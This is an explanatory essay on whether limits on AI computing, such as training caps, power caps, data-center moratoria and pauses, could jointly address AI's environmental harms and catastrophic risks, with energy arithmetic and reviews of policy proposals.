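# Limits on AI Computing as a Shared Answer to Environmental Harm and Catastrophic Risk

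## Two worries about AI computing, and the limits proposed for it

Artificial intelligence depends on large amounts of computing. Environmental critics object to this computing because it uses electricity, water and land, causes pollution and affects the climate. Catastrophic-risk advocates want to slow or limit AI because they fear it could cause mass harm or that people could lose control of it. Both groups might ask for compute restraint, which means any measure that caps, pauses or slows the growth of AI computing or its use for building stronger models. Some people argue that a single limit would address both worries.

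### Compute and data centers

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model and, by extension, the chips that do the calculating. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Rules can limit either the total number of FLOP or the speed of calculation, measured in FLOP per second. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention regulatory proposals that set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for training one model and others that set a threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster of chips.

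Training is the computing that builds a model. Developers train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants by running an enormous body of text through them and adjusting their internal numbers until their predictions improve. Recent training runs for the most advanced models take around 10^26 operations, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. If every person on Earth did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. Inference is the computing that runs the finished model for its users. Ostrovsky estimates that one chatbot answer takes roughly 10^14 operations, so a trillion answers take about as much computing as one large training run. AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, need far more computing per request than a chatbot does.

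Both kinds of work happen in data centers, which are buildings full of computers. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and operators pack the chips tightly so they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard cabinet, a little over two meters tall, that holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, ten times what a cabinet in an ordinary data center usually draws. All of that power ends up as heat. Some sites remove it by evaporating water, while others blow air over refrigerator coils, which saves water but tends to use more electricity. Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses, occupies 875 acres and at full size will need about as much electricity as Seattle.

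### Harm from making and running AI

The first worry is about what this machinery consumes and emits. A gas turbine beside a data center gives off the same nitrogen dioxide whether the chips inside are training a capable model, training a poor one or drafting emails. The harm doesn't depend on what the model can do, or on whether the work produces a model at all. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, failures and unreleased models as on a final training run.

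Some of the damage is local. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data center, and University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighborhoods. Nationally, data centers use less water than people often suppose. According to Epoch AI, US data centers directly used about 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, compared with about 36.5 trillion for agriculture, though a small national total doesn't rule out local shortages. The effect on household electricity bills is less clear. Ostrovsky notes that prices in US states with many data centers often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter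 of that rise to the data center buildout.

Estimates of the global total usually come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. The agency at first projected that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects approximately 1,000. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*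 (2026) specifies that this figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments continue in the direction they have already set.

These totals cover all data centers, not only those used for AI. AI accounts for only part of the electricity use but most of its rapid growth. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA had earlier projected that it would triple by 2030. In the November outlook, emissions grow by 70% over the same period, more slowly than electricity use. Emissions also depend heavily on location. Kitson reports that in 2030 the agency expects natural gas to supply around 60% of data center electricity in the United States, coal to supply nearly half of the energy for AI data centers in China, and renewables to cover around 70% in the European Union.

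### From operations to electricity

Some limits count FLOP and others count electricity. One formula connects them:

energy = FLOP / (FLOP per joule × utilization)

A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second. FLOP per joule is the maximum number of operations the whole facility could perform for each joule it draws, including the energy used for cooling and all other overhead. Utilization is the fraction of that maximum the chips achieve. They fall short of it because they spend much of their time waiting for data, and the formula assumes that the facility draws full power while they wait.

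A run of 10^26 FLOP, at a facility capable of 10^12 FLOP per joule and running at 40% utilization, would perform 4 × 10^11 useful operations per joule. It would therefore need 10^26 / (4 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^14 joules, or about 69 gigawatt-hours (one gigawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^12 joules). That would supply about 6,600 American households for a year, at the daily average that Ostrovsky gives, but it is only about one seven-thousandth of what the world's data centers used in 2025.

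The hardware figures are illustrative, and the 10^12 in particular needs checking. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule when it works with 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Most frontier training now uses coarser 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database explains, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. That gives 2.8 × 10^12 for the chip alone. The chip needs other processors, networking and cooling around it, however, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility draws 2.44 times the power of its AI chips. Dividing by 2.44 leaves a little over 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, close to the assumed value. (The 2.44 comes from a newer Nvidia system. For H100 machines, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a server overhead of 1.82, and with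 a further 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and losses the product is 2.2 to 2.5, so the answer barely moves.)

Newer sites are more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene will deliver 2 × 10^21 operations per second from a planned 1.2 gigawatts, or about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which would lower the example's energy use to about 42 gigawatt-hours. The figure of 69 gigawatt-hours is therefore fair for the H100 generation but high for the latest hardware. It will become more outdated, because leading chips gain roughly 40% in energy efficiency each year, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports. Utilization matters about as much. The original example uses 93 gigawatt-hours at 30% utilization and 56 at 50%. Real runs can also be larger: xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take around 350 gigawatt-hours under the original assumptions.

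Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which it is used, but the two are easily confused. A small site drawing 29 megawatts would use the 69 gigawatt-hours in a hundred days. Abilene at its full planned size, again at 40% utilization, could finish the same 10^26 operations in about a day and a half. All the world's AI data centers together had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

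### Harm from what a capable model does

The second worry concerns what a model can do, or what it lets someone else do, and it would remain even if every data center ran on solar power and recycled water. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Chin traces each danger from a hazard through an event to a consequence, and where possible treats the model's capability, not the electricity used to build it, as the hazard. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls such capabilities dual-use because the same knowledge is useful in medical research.

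Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, give a longer list of fears, from mass disinformation and cyberattacks to economic destabilization and a permanent loss of human control. The evidence for these harms differs in kind from the evidence in Memphis, where researchers could measure the air. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that aviation has a record of past failures from which to calculate risk, whereas advanced AI systems are new and opaque and may fail in ways that nobody can predict.

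They argue for limiting compute because nobody can yet measure danger directly, while anyone with access to the records can count operations, and the count is available before the model exists. Compute also tracks capability reasonably well. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. The compute used to train top models grew about 1.5 billion times over fourteen years. Al Ramiah and colleagues still call compute an indirect proxy, and they expect better training methods to make any fixed threshold obsolete.

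One person can hold both worries without contradiction. Chin includes environmental risk among six catastrophic risks from AI, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, two forms of lost control and geopolitical conflict. Still, environmental harm comes from the resources that computing uses up, while the other harm comes from the abilities that it produces.

### Five forms of restraint

Proposals to restrain AI computing take five main forms.

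A training cap limits the compute, measured in FLOP, that may go into one model. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could not legally do the 10^26 FLOP run in the example above, but could train any number of smaller models.

A power cap limits the electricity that AI computing may use, at one site or across a country. Operators still decide what to compute within that limit.

A construction moratorium is a temporary ban on building data centers, and sometimes on upgrading them. Those already in operation keep running.

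A pause on stronger models temporarily forbids developers from training anything more capable than an agreed level. The "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues defines that level with a FLOP threshold, so their pause is also a training cap.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the strongest models, whether or not total compute falls. A developer might wait some months before training its next large model and keep its chips running in the meantime to serve customers.

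Developers who cross the FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act take on extra duties but may continue training, so the threshold is not a cap.

All five limits act on computing at some point, but they restrict different things. Much of the environmental harm is proportional to use, so a small limit does a small amount of good by reducing the gas burned for electricity. Catastrophic harm may not be proportional in this way. A limit that leaves a dangerous capability within reach could prevent very little, however much electricity it saves, while one that keeps the capability out of reach might barely reduce electricity use. Is a measure a remedy for both harms if it reduces each somewhat, or must it reduce each by as much as the people who fear that harm would demand if it were the only harm?

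## The argument that one limit would meet both worries

At its simplest, the case for a shared limit asks only that the limit reduce each harm somewhat. Written out, it has four premises.

1. Growth in AI computing drives environmental harm.
2. The same growth drives the risk of catastrophe.
3. A limit on that growth would reduce both.
4. People can support the limit for different reasons, so neither group has to persuade the other.

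If all four claims are true, environmental critics and catastrophic-risk advocates each have a reason to support a limit, but it may not be the best thing for either group to ask for. A town that wants cleaner air might get it sooner from a ban on gas turbines. Someone who fears AI-assisted bioweapons might get more from rules on which models companies may release.

### Degrowth and superintelligence

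An early version of the argument came from environmental thought. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, links dangerous AI to degrowth, a school of thought that rejects endless economic growth and favors a smaller economy in which people share more and consume less. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people in pursuing virtually any goal. Most writers on the subject had asked how programmers could give such a system the right goals. Pueyo assumes the programmers have succeeded and asks what happens when companies use the system in a lightly regulated market.

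In this thought experiment the companies that grow fastest displace the rest, by a process like natural selection, whatever their managers happen to want. Growth depends on the earnings that companies keep, which Pueyo writes for all of them together as:

retained earnings = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

F is total production, which depends on labor (L), capital (K), natural resources and the state of the environment. The subtracted terms cover wages (w), payments to the households that own the capital (i), depreciation (δ) and taxes (g). A company that shrinks any of these can outgrow its rivals. Wages therefore fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines cost less. Owners lose their income too, because a company that pays no profits to households grows faster than one that does. Companies replace senior managers with machines, and in the end they produce mostly for one another.

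Such companies would waste very little, but they would use the savings to expand. A rebound effect is the rise in total use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. Pueyo expects extreme efficiency to bring an extreme rebound effect, and with it widespread ecological disruption.

Pueyo finds some hope in this because economic elites can protect themselves from environmental damage but not from machines that replace them, so they might come to support a different economy. He proposes democratic control of markets and a scorecard of each company's social and environmental conduct, which might also cover how dangerous its software is, but he does not propose a cap on computing. He hopes that weaker competition would slow technical change, and doubts that governments could simply prohibit dangerous features in AI. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2015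 that nobody knew how to write rules for such a variety of software. Later compute thresholds partly avoid this difficulty because regulators count operations instead of describing software.

The thought experiment, which isn't a forecast, assumes that technology is nearly perfect and that governments barely restrain companies. Under those assumptions, competition for growth is enough to produce both harms, even if every AI does what its owner intends.

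### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, build on Pueyo's paper and give the argument its fullest academic form. They work in post-growth economics, which covers degrowth and other views that reject rising GDP as the goal of rich countries. AI researchers use "alignment problem" to mean the difficulty of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues say that the economy has its own alignment problem because it rewards growth instead of wellbeing within environmental limits. They see little reason to expect the AI that companies build in this economy to be better aligned.

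They support the first premise by pointing to how hard it is to separate economic growth from resource use. If AI made the economy grow explosively, they argue, the scale of activity would outweigh any gains in efficiency. For the second premise, they cite a 2023 survey of computer scientists in which 38% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, although about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. They also cite the rapid growth in training compute. But the survey measures opinion and compute is only an input, so neither shows how much danger further growth would add.

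One part of the remedy O'Neill and colleagues propose is satisficing, which they define as meeting several separate thresholds at once without taking any single goal to an extreme. Optimizing, by contrast, pushes one quantity as high as it will go. The thresholds come from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the least that people need for a decent life, and its outer ring marks the most pressure that the planet can bear. A good economy stays between the two. O'Neill and colleagues contrast satisficing with the "paperclip maximizer", a machine imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything into them, including people. They find such a disaster harder to imagine if the goal includes a notion of "enough".

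There are two reasons for doubt. A company that seeks profit doesn't have to train its models to seek profit, so a growth-driven economy doesn't automatically produce growth-driven AI. And a system whose goal is to keep every threshold safe might still gather more power and resources than it needs, because each addition makes failure a little less likely. The point about incentives is easier to accept, because companies competing for market share have less reason to slow down for safety tests.

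O'Neill and colleagues propose capping resource use through physical limits on energy or materials. For AI, a government could restrict data center electricity or set a "compute budget". A cap is meant to prevent the rebound effect. If chips become more efficient under a fixed electricity cap, companies can do more computing but can't draw more power. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest Pigouvian taxes, which charge users for environmental damage so that a resource-intensive use of AI goes ahead only if the benefits justify the cost.

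They also want developers to prioritize tool AI, meaning specialized systems that people use to solve particular problems, over agentic AI, which makes decisions on people's behalf. They cite a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. This restricts the kind of model but not the amount of computing, since training a tool could take far more computing than training an agent.

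O'Neill and colleagues end their argument with a policy roadmap that lists remedies for each problem. They list resource caps and taxes for the rebound effect, and a change in economic goals, satisficing and tool AI for the alignment problem. For the race between companies, they list democratic ownership and not-for-profit business models. They trace environmental harm and catastrophic risk to the same cause, the pursuit of growth, but they don't rely on one limit to prevent both.

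They also do not want to rule out advanced AI. They imagine that AI as capable as people could help democratic societies distribute goods by need instead of by price. A catastrophic-risk advocate who thinks nobody can yet control such a system would object to building it for any purpose.

O'Neill and colleagues want AI researchers to study post-growth work on sufficiency and ownership. They also want post-growth researchers to recognize that AI could be more dangerous than climate change or species loss, which is a large concession from sustainability scholars.

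### McKibben's case for a pause

In *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, a February 2026 essay, the climate writer Bill McKibben supports a moratorium on building data centers. He wants people to pause before they remake society and before they put far more carbon into the atmosphere. He doesn't claim to know how powerful AI will become, and his argument for a pause doesn't depend on the answer. He mentions both a Microsoft executive's prediction that AI will wipe out white-collar computer jobs within 18 months and the researcher Gary Marcus's view that language models may be near the limit of their abilities.

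McKibben is more definite about carbon emissions. Grid operators can't add power fast enough, so developers generate their own, usually with gas turbines on site. He cites researchers at Urgewald, an environmental group, who estimate that roughly 37% of the gas plant capacity proposed in the previous two years is linked to data centers and AI. He also warns against trusting every forecast. A developer may apply in four or five places for a single project, and by one estimate there are five to ten times as many requests for grid connections as there are data centers that companies will build.

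If society decides it wants the technology, McKibben would require developers to supply their own new clean energy, so a pause is only his temporary answer to the carbon problem. His social worries center on jobs, the speed of change and a campaign that used an AI platform to send California regulators more than 20,000 comments against clean air standards. These worries also differ from a fear of engineered pandemics or human extinction.

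### Volume, power source and place

McKibben's clean energy condition raises a problem for the first premise. The carbon emissions from running a data center depend on two quantities:

emissions = electricity used × emissions per unit of electricity

A limit on computing reduces the electricity used, but not the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. Assuming round figures of one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for coal power and 0.4 tonnes for gas, the 69-gigawatt-hour training run from the earlier example emits 69,000 tonnes on coal and about 28,000 on gas. On new wind or solar power, it emits almost nothing while it runs. Moving the run from coal to gas cuts emissions more than halving its electricity use would, and moving it to clean power removes nearly all of them without any limit.

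The environmental harm also depends on where a data center is. Nitrogen dioxide harms the people who live near the turbines, and a data center that evaporates water does more damage in a dry county than in a wet one. Regulators can deal with much of this through local permits, without deciding how much computing the world should do.

So growth in computing harms the climate only as long as clean power fails to keep up. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) make the same point in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the German Informatics Society. The cost of training leading models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, which they say suggests a larger carbon footprint unless grids decarbonize. Efforts to cut emissions have fallen short so far. They report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though the company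 had improved its efficiency and bought more renewable power. Microsoft's rose 29% from 2020, largely because of AI infrastructure. Both figures cover whole companies, so they overstate what AI alone has added.

It also matters whether the clean power is new. If a data center buys the output of an existing wind farm, the homes and factories that used to rely on it may turn to gas. Plans for reaching net zero emissions already count on new renewable electricity for cars and heating. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) points out that meeting that demand without gas would take aggressive policy, and that the high-voltage transmission network would have to grow to between three and five times its present size.

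Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on ever-larger language models, that renewable energy also harms the environment and that data centers using it leave less for other purposes. They also thought it unfair that people in the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas while developers build the largest models for English and nothing comparable for Dhivehi, the Maldivian language. On this view, even modest emissions can be unjust, and developers should weigh the environmental harm before deciding to build a bigger model.

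Clean power also doesn't prevent some of AI's harms. Schön and colleagues follow AI hardware from mining through chip manufacturing to electronic waste, all of which would continue if data centers ran on solar power. They are most concerned about damage from how people use AI, rather than from the resources it consumes. One of their case studies is the oil and gas industry. A solar-powered model that helped a company extract more oil would harm the climate however little electricity it used. Pueyo notes that, in an extreme case, energy use could grow until waste heat alone warmed the planet, even if all the power came from nuclear fusion.

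A critic concerned mainly about carbon has a good alternative to a limit if governments insist on new clean power. But only building less will address the concerns of a critic who objects to the mines, the factories and the loss of farmland, because those harms grow with the amount built.

### One input, two mechanisms

The second premise is that the same growth also drives catastrophic risk. Compute contributes to both harms, but by different routes. Chin describes an environmental pathway in which demand for AI leads to energy-intensive data centers, which do harm when they run on carbon-intensive power. Chin writes that this hazard, unlike those behind weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, is "not tied to AI model capabilities". Chin's proposed remedies are more efficient training and data centers, clean energy and carbon removal. For a sudden loss of control, by contrast, Chin suggests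 that developers halt when their models approach dangerous levels of automated research, a point that depends on what the models can do.

Environmental harm and catastrophic risk can come from different data centers, as two imaginary 100-megawatt sites show. The first runs wholly on new clean power and trains a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The second runs on coal and serves only a model that translates recipes. At one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the second site emits about 876,000 tonnes a year. If only one site could be closed, someone worried about the climate would choose the coal-powered one and someone worried about catastrophe would choose the clean one, and each would gain little from the other's choice.

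Now suppose a regulator halves the power available to both sites. The coal site's emissions fall to 438,000 tonnes, which is half the reduction that closing it would have achieved. Under the assumptions of the earlier training example, the clean site takes 58 days instead of 29 to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the danger begins once the model exists, the limit delays it by 29 days.

Those days help only if people use them, for example to test the model or prepare defenses. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, an opinion piece against a construction moratorium, doubt that anyone would benefit. They accept that pausing data centers means pausing AI, since AI development depends on computing, but they say that this "doesn't buy time for safety" and merely rations progress through politics. Their point that a data center pause would pause AI supports the third premise,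 because many catastrophic-risk advocates want such a pause. The rest of their objection is a prediction about what people would do with the time.

A regulator could satisfy both groups by forbidding both sites. A general moratorium on construction would do this if neither site had been built yet. But a moratorium is the broadest remedy the groups could share, and it would also place the greatest burden on everyone else. It would forbid even a data center that ran on new clean power and served only the recipe translator, though neither group has much objection to such a data center.

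Many data centers train some models and serve others, on grids that mix coal, gas and renewables, and the same site can draw objections over both environmental harm and catastrophic risk. xAI, which installed the gas turbines in Memphis, also trains some of the world's largest models, so a limit there would offer something to each group. If xAI replaced the turbines with clean power, much of the environmental objection would go, but the objection over catastrophic risk would remain unchanged.

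### Agreement without a shared reason

The fourth premise describes what legal scholars call an incompletely theorized agreement. Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on a particular result and on modest reasons for it. When an abstract question divides them, they turn to a more concrete one. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) give the example of protecting endangered species. People can support the same law whether they believe in duties to nature, value stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine.

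Agreements of this sort can leave different questions unsettled. People may share an abstract principle, such as racial equality, but disagree about a particular case, such as affirmative action. They may share a mid-level rule, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government, but disagree about its foundations and how to apply it. Sunstein is most interested in agreement on concrete outcomes. For example, people can accept a 60-mile-per-hour speed limit, and its application to a particular driver, without much of a theory of criminal punishment.

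Environmental critics and catastrophic-risk advocates who agree on the principle of limiting AI computing still have to turn it into a concrete rule, such as "No developer may use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model." A highway speed limit can serve several purposes with one number, because slower cars burn less fuel and kill fewer people. Computing has no obvious equivalent. Environmental critics would want the limit based on megawatts, tonnes of carbon or gallons of water, while catastrophic-risk advocates would want it based on FLOP or on direct tests of what a model can do.

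In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, hoping to reconcile researchers who study present harms, such as algorithmic bias, with those who study the long-term dangers of more advanced systems. They argue that such an agreement is suitable when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the parties urgently need to act on a shared practical problem. As a precedent, they cite Cold War scientists who opposed anti-missile defenses. These scientists maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals, won over officials and helped to prepare the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarreled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to influence policy.

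Stix and Maas suggest topics such as military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing risky research, but not computing or the environment, so a compute limit would be a new application. It meets their conditions only in part. Disagreement about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe looks hard to settle soon, and both groups feel the matter is urgent. It is less clear that they share a practical problem, since people who want different data centers closed may have only a target industry in common.

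Stix and Maas also argue that, for these agreements to last, the parties should tie them to specific, actionable policies and avoid provisions that advances in AI would make obsolete. A training cap is specific and actionable but likely to become obsolete, because even Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose one, expect better training methods to overtake any fixed threshold. If the parties settle for a vague principle instead, Stix and Maas expect them to stop arguing openly about their differences and still get no working policy.

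Even a precise agreement can be fragile. The parties have not worked out where their reasons diverge, so none of them knows which change in circumstances will end it. Plentiful clean power might be one such change. Stix and Maas add that a hasty agreement on one policy can end discussion that would have led everyone to prefer another. Here, the alternative might be two measures, a clean power requirement for data centers to address environmental harm and a training cap for the largest models to address catastrophic risk.

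Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want researchers to share a broad idea of harm rather than set theory aside. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Environmental harm from training then counts as a safety matter, along with bias and terrorism. A common definition would give the two groups a reason to work together. But they also want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, which means comparing measurable pollution with an uncertain catastrophe. An incompletely theorized agreement appeals to people partly because it lets them avoid that comparison.

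They may only be putting it off. Sunstein notes that legislators often create agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and leave the details to people who took no part in the agreement. For a compute limit, those details would include the exemptions. Environmental critics could accept an exemption for data centers that run on new clean power, but catastrophic-risk advocates could not, because one of the two imaginary sites uses such power to train its dangerous model. The advocates could accept an exemption for sites that only serve harmless models, but the critics could not, because the other site does so on coal power. If the drafters grant both exemptions to please everyone, the law would stop neither site.

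## What each proposal limits: model training, electricity or buildings

A limit on AI computing could apply to the operations used to train one model, the megawatts that data centers draw, the construction of new buildings, or the share of a company's chips used for research. This choice can matter more than how strict the limit is, because even a very strict training cap can leave electricity use almost unchanged.

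### Ceilings on the training of one model

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", under which governments would enforce a training cap mainly by controlling chips. Manufacturers could build the cap into the hardware, or fix which chips can work together so that nobody can assemble a cluster large enough to exceed the cap. A global registry would track chips from factory to owner, and sellers would verify their customers' identities. Governments would also control exports and could set quotas on chip production.

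A production quota would lower electricity use directly because there would be fewer chips to power. Under the other measures, a chip can run at full power all year as long as no single model receives more than the permitted number of operations. Better methods would weaken a fixed ceiling on operations, so Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it, for example when a new model matches the best earlier results with less compute. A lower ceiling would delay dangerous capabilities longer, but it still wouldn't limit how many chips are running.

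The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The coalition would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, to keep companies from improving today's best models in large steps. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models anyone can download, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so new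 runs of that size would be illegal.

The coalition would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, to make secret training runs impractical. Scher and colleagues rate the H100 at 989 × 10^12 operations per second. At 40% utilization, 16 of them perform about 6.3 × 10^15 useful operations per second and would need five years to reach 10^24 operations. They could reach 10^22 operations in 18 days, so people could still train small models in private.

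A ceiling on operations doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed under 10^24 FLOP could, after three years, train a model as capable as one that once took 2.7 × 10^25. A single advance can also cut the requirement suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues therefore want the coalition to restrict research on more capable general models as well. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that monitored runs used only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here.

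The draft would do far less to limit electricity use. Existing chips would stay in service in monitored facilities, and people could keep using current AI. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and the chips would stop drawing power, which environmental critics would welcome. But Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to preserve the safe use of existing models. They hope for supporters who aren't worried about losing control of AI, and they mention geopolitical instability, unemployment and misuse as other reasons to back a halt, but not environmental harm.

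### The electricity in a single run

The earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP, used about 69 gigawatt-hours. The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours, or 485,000 gigawatt-hours, in 2025. So the run's share is

69 / 485,000 = 0.00014, or about 0.014%

On the newest hardware, the run would take 42 gigawatt-hours, or 0.009% of data center electricity. Even a run the size of Grok 4's would take 350 gigawatt-hours under the original assumptions, or 0.07%. To save 1%, regulators would have to prevent about 70 runs of 10^26 FLOP every year and keep those chips from being used for anything else. A developer that trained ten models of 10^25 FLOP instead of one of 10^26 would comply with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and use the same amount of electricity.

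Many leading models need less computing than this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained most of those it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, according to its chief science officer (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A commenter on the forum LessWrong adds that the count includes the later stages of training, and calls the figure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). If developers can build a powerful model with fewer chips, inspectors have to find and monitor smaller clusters. The electricity argument also gets weaker, because a government saves less power by forbidding a dangerous model that needs less computing.

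### What companies use their chips for

A cap on model training could save much more electricity than one large run uses if competition to train the best model drives the rest of the buildout. Developers test methods in many smaller runs before a large one. Afterwards, the better model attracts customers, and the company needs more chips to serve them. A developer barred from training the next large model has less reason to pay for the experiments, and perhaps less reason to order the next data center.

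Company accounts give this argument some support. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60% to 40%. Two smaller Chinese developers spent a much larger share on research. Minimax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of the year.

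More recent figures show no steady shift of compute from research to customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) collects estimates that put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic may be moving in the opposite direction. Using the registration statement the company filed to sell shares to the public, Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The remainder covers research, internal use and free use of Claude, so it overstates the research share.

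These are shares of spending, and shares of electricity may differ somewhat because a dollar buys different amounts of power and computing on different chips. They also combine final training runs with the experiments and failures around them. Ostrovsky reports that those experiments and failures use many times as much compute as the final runs. At its full planned size, Stargate Abilene could complete ten runs of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, leaving about fifty weeks of the year for other work.

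A training cap directly limits only a small part of what companies do, and its effect on energy use depends on how the rest of their work changes. For example, a company might spend 60% of its electricity on research and training, and a cap might make half of that work pointless. If the chips that did this work then stand idle, the company's electricity use falls by up to 30%. If the company uses them to serve customers, its electricity use stays about the same.

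The second outcome looks more likely in the short term. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development or customers, and the company reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. It also buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, so it couldn't quickly reduce its capacity even if it lost interest in training. Over a longer period, a cap might slow new orders for chips. It might also speed them up, because developers can get better answers from a model of permitted size by letting it work longer on each question, which takes more inference.

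### Ceilings on power and bans on new buildings

A developer under a power cap can still put its largest training run first. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 69 gigawatt-hours, an average of 7.9 megawatts over a year. To stop a developer from finishing such a run within a year, a government would have to hold that developer below about 8 megawatts, or below 5 with the newest hardware. Abilene alone will draw 1,200 megawatts. Enforcing the 10^24 FLOP ceiling of Scher and colleagues through electricity would require a limit of about 79 kilowatts, which is less than one standard cabinet of 72 AI chips draws. Nobody is proposing a power cap nearly that tight. At realistic levels, such as the fixed budget for data center electricity that O'Neill and colleagues suggest, the biggest runs would still fit. The cap would restrict the much larger volume of experiments and customer requests, and could slow AI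 progress that way.

The effect of a construction moratorium depends on how much growth it prevents. McKibben supports a moratorium, and a federal bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez includes one. A worldwide moratorium that prevented all the growth after 2025 in the International Energy Agency's November projection would save about 515 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, as much as nearly 7,500 training runs of 10^26 FLOP would use. Real savings would be smaller, because no moratorium covers the whole world and many of the buildings are already under construction.

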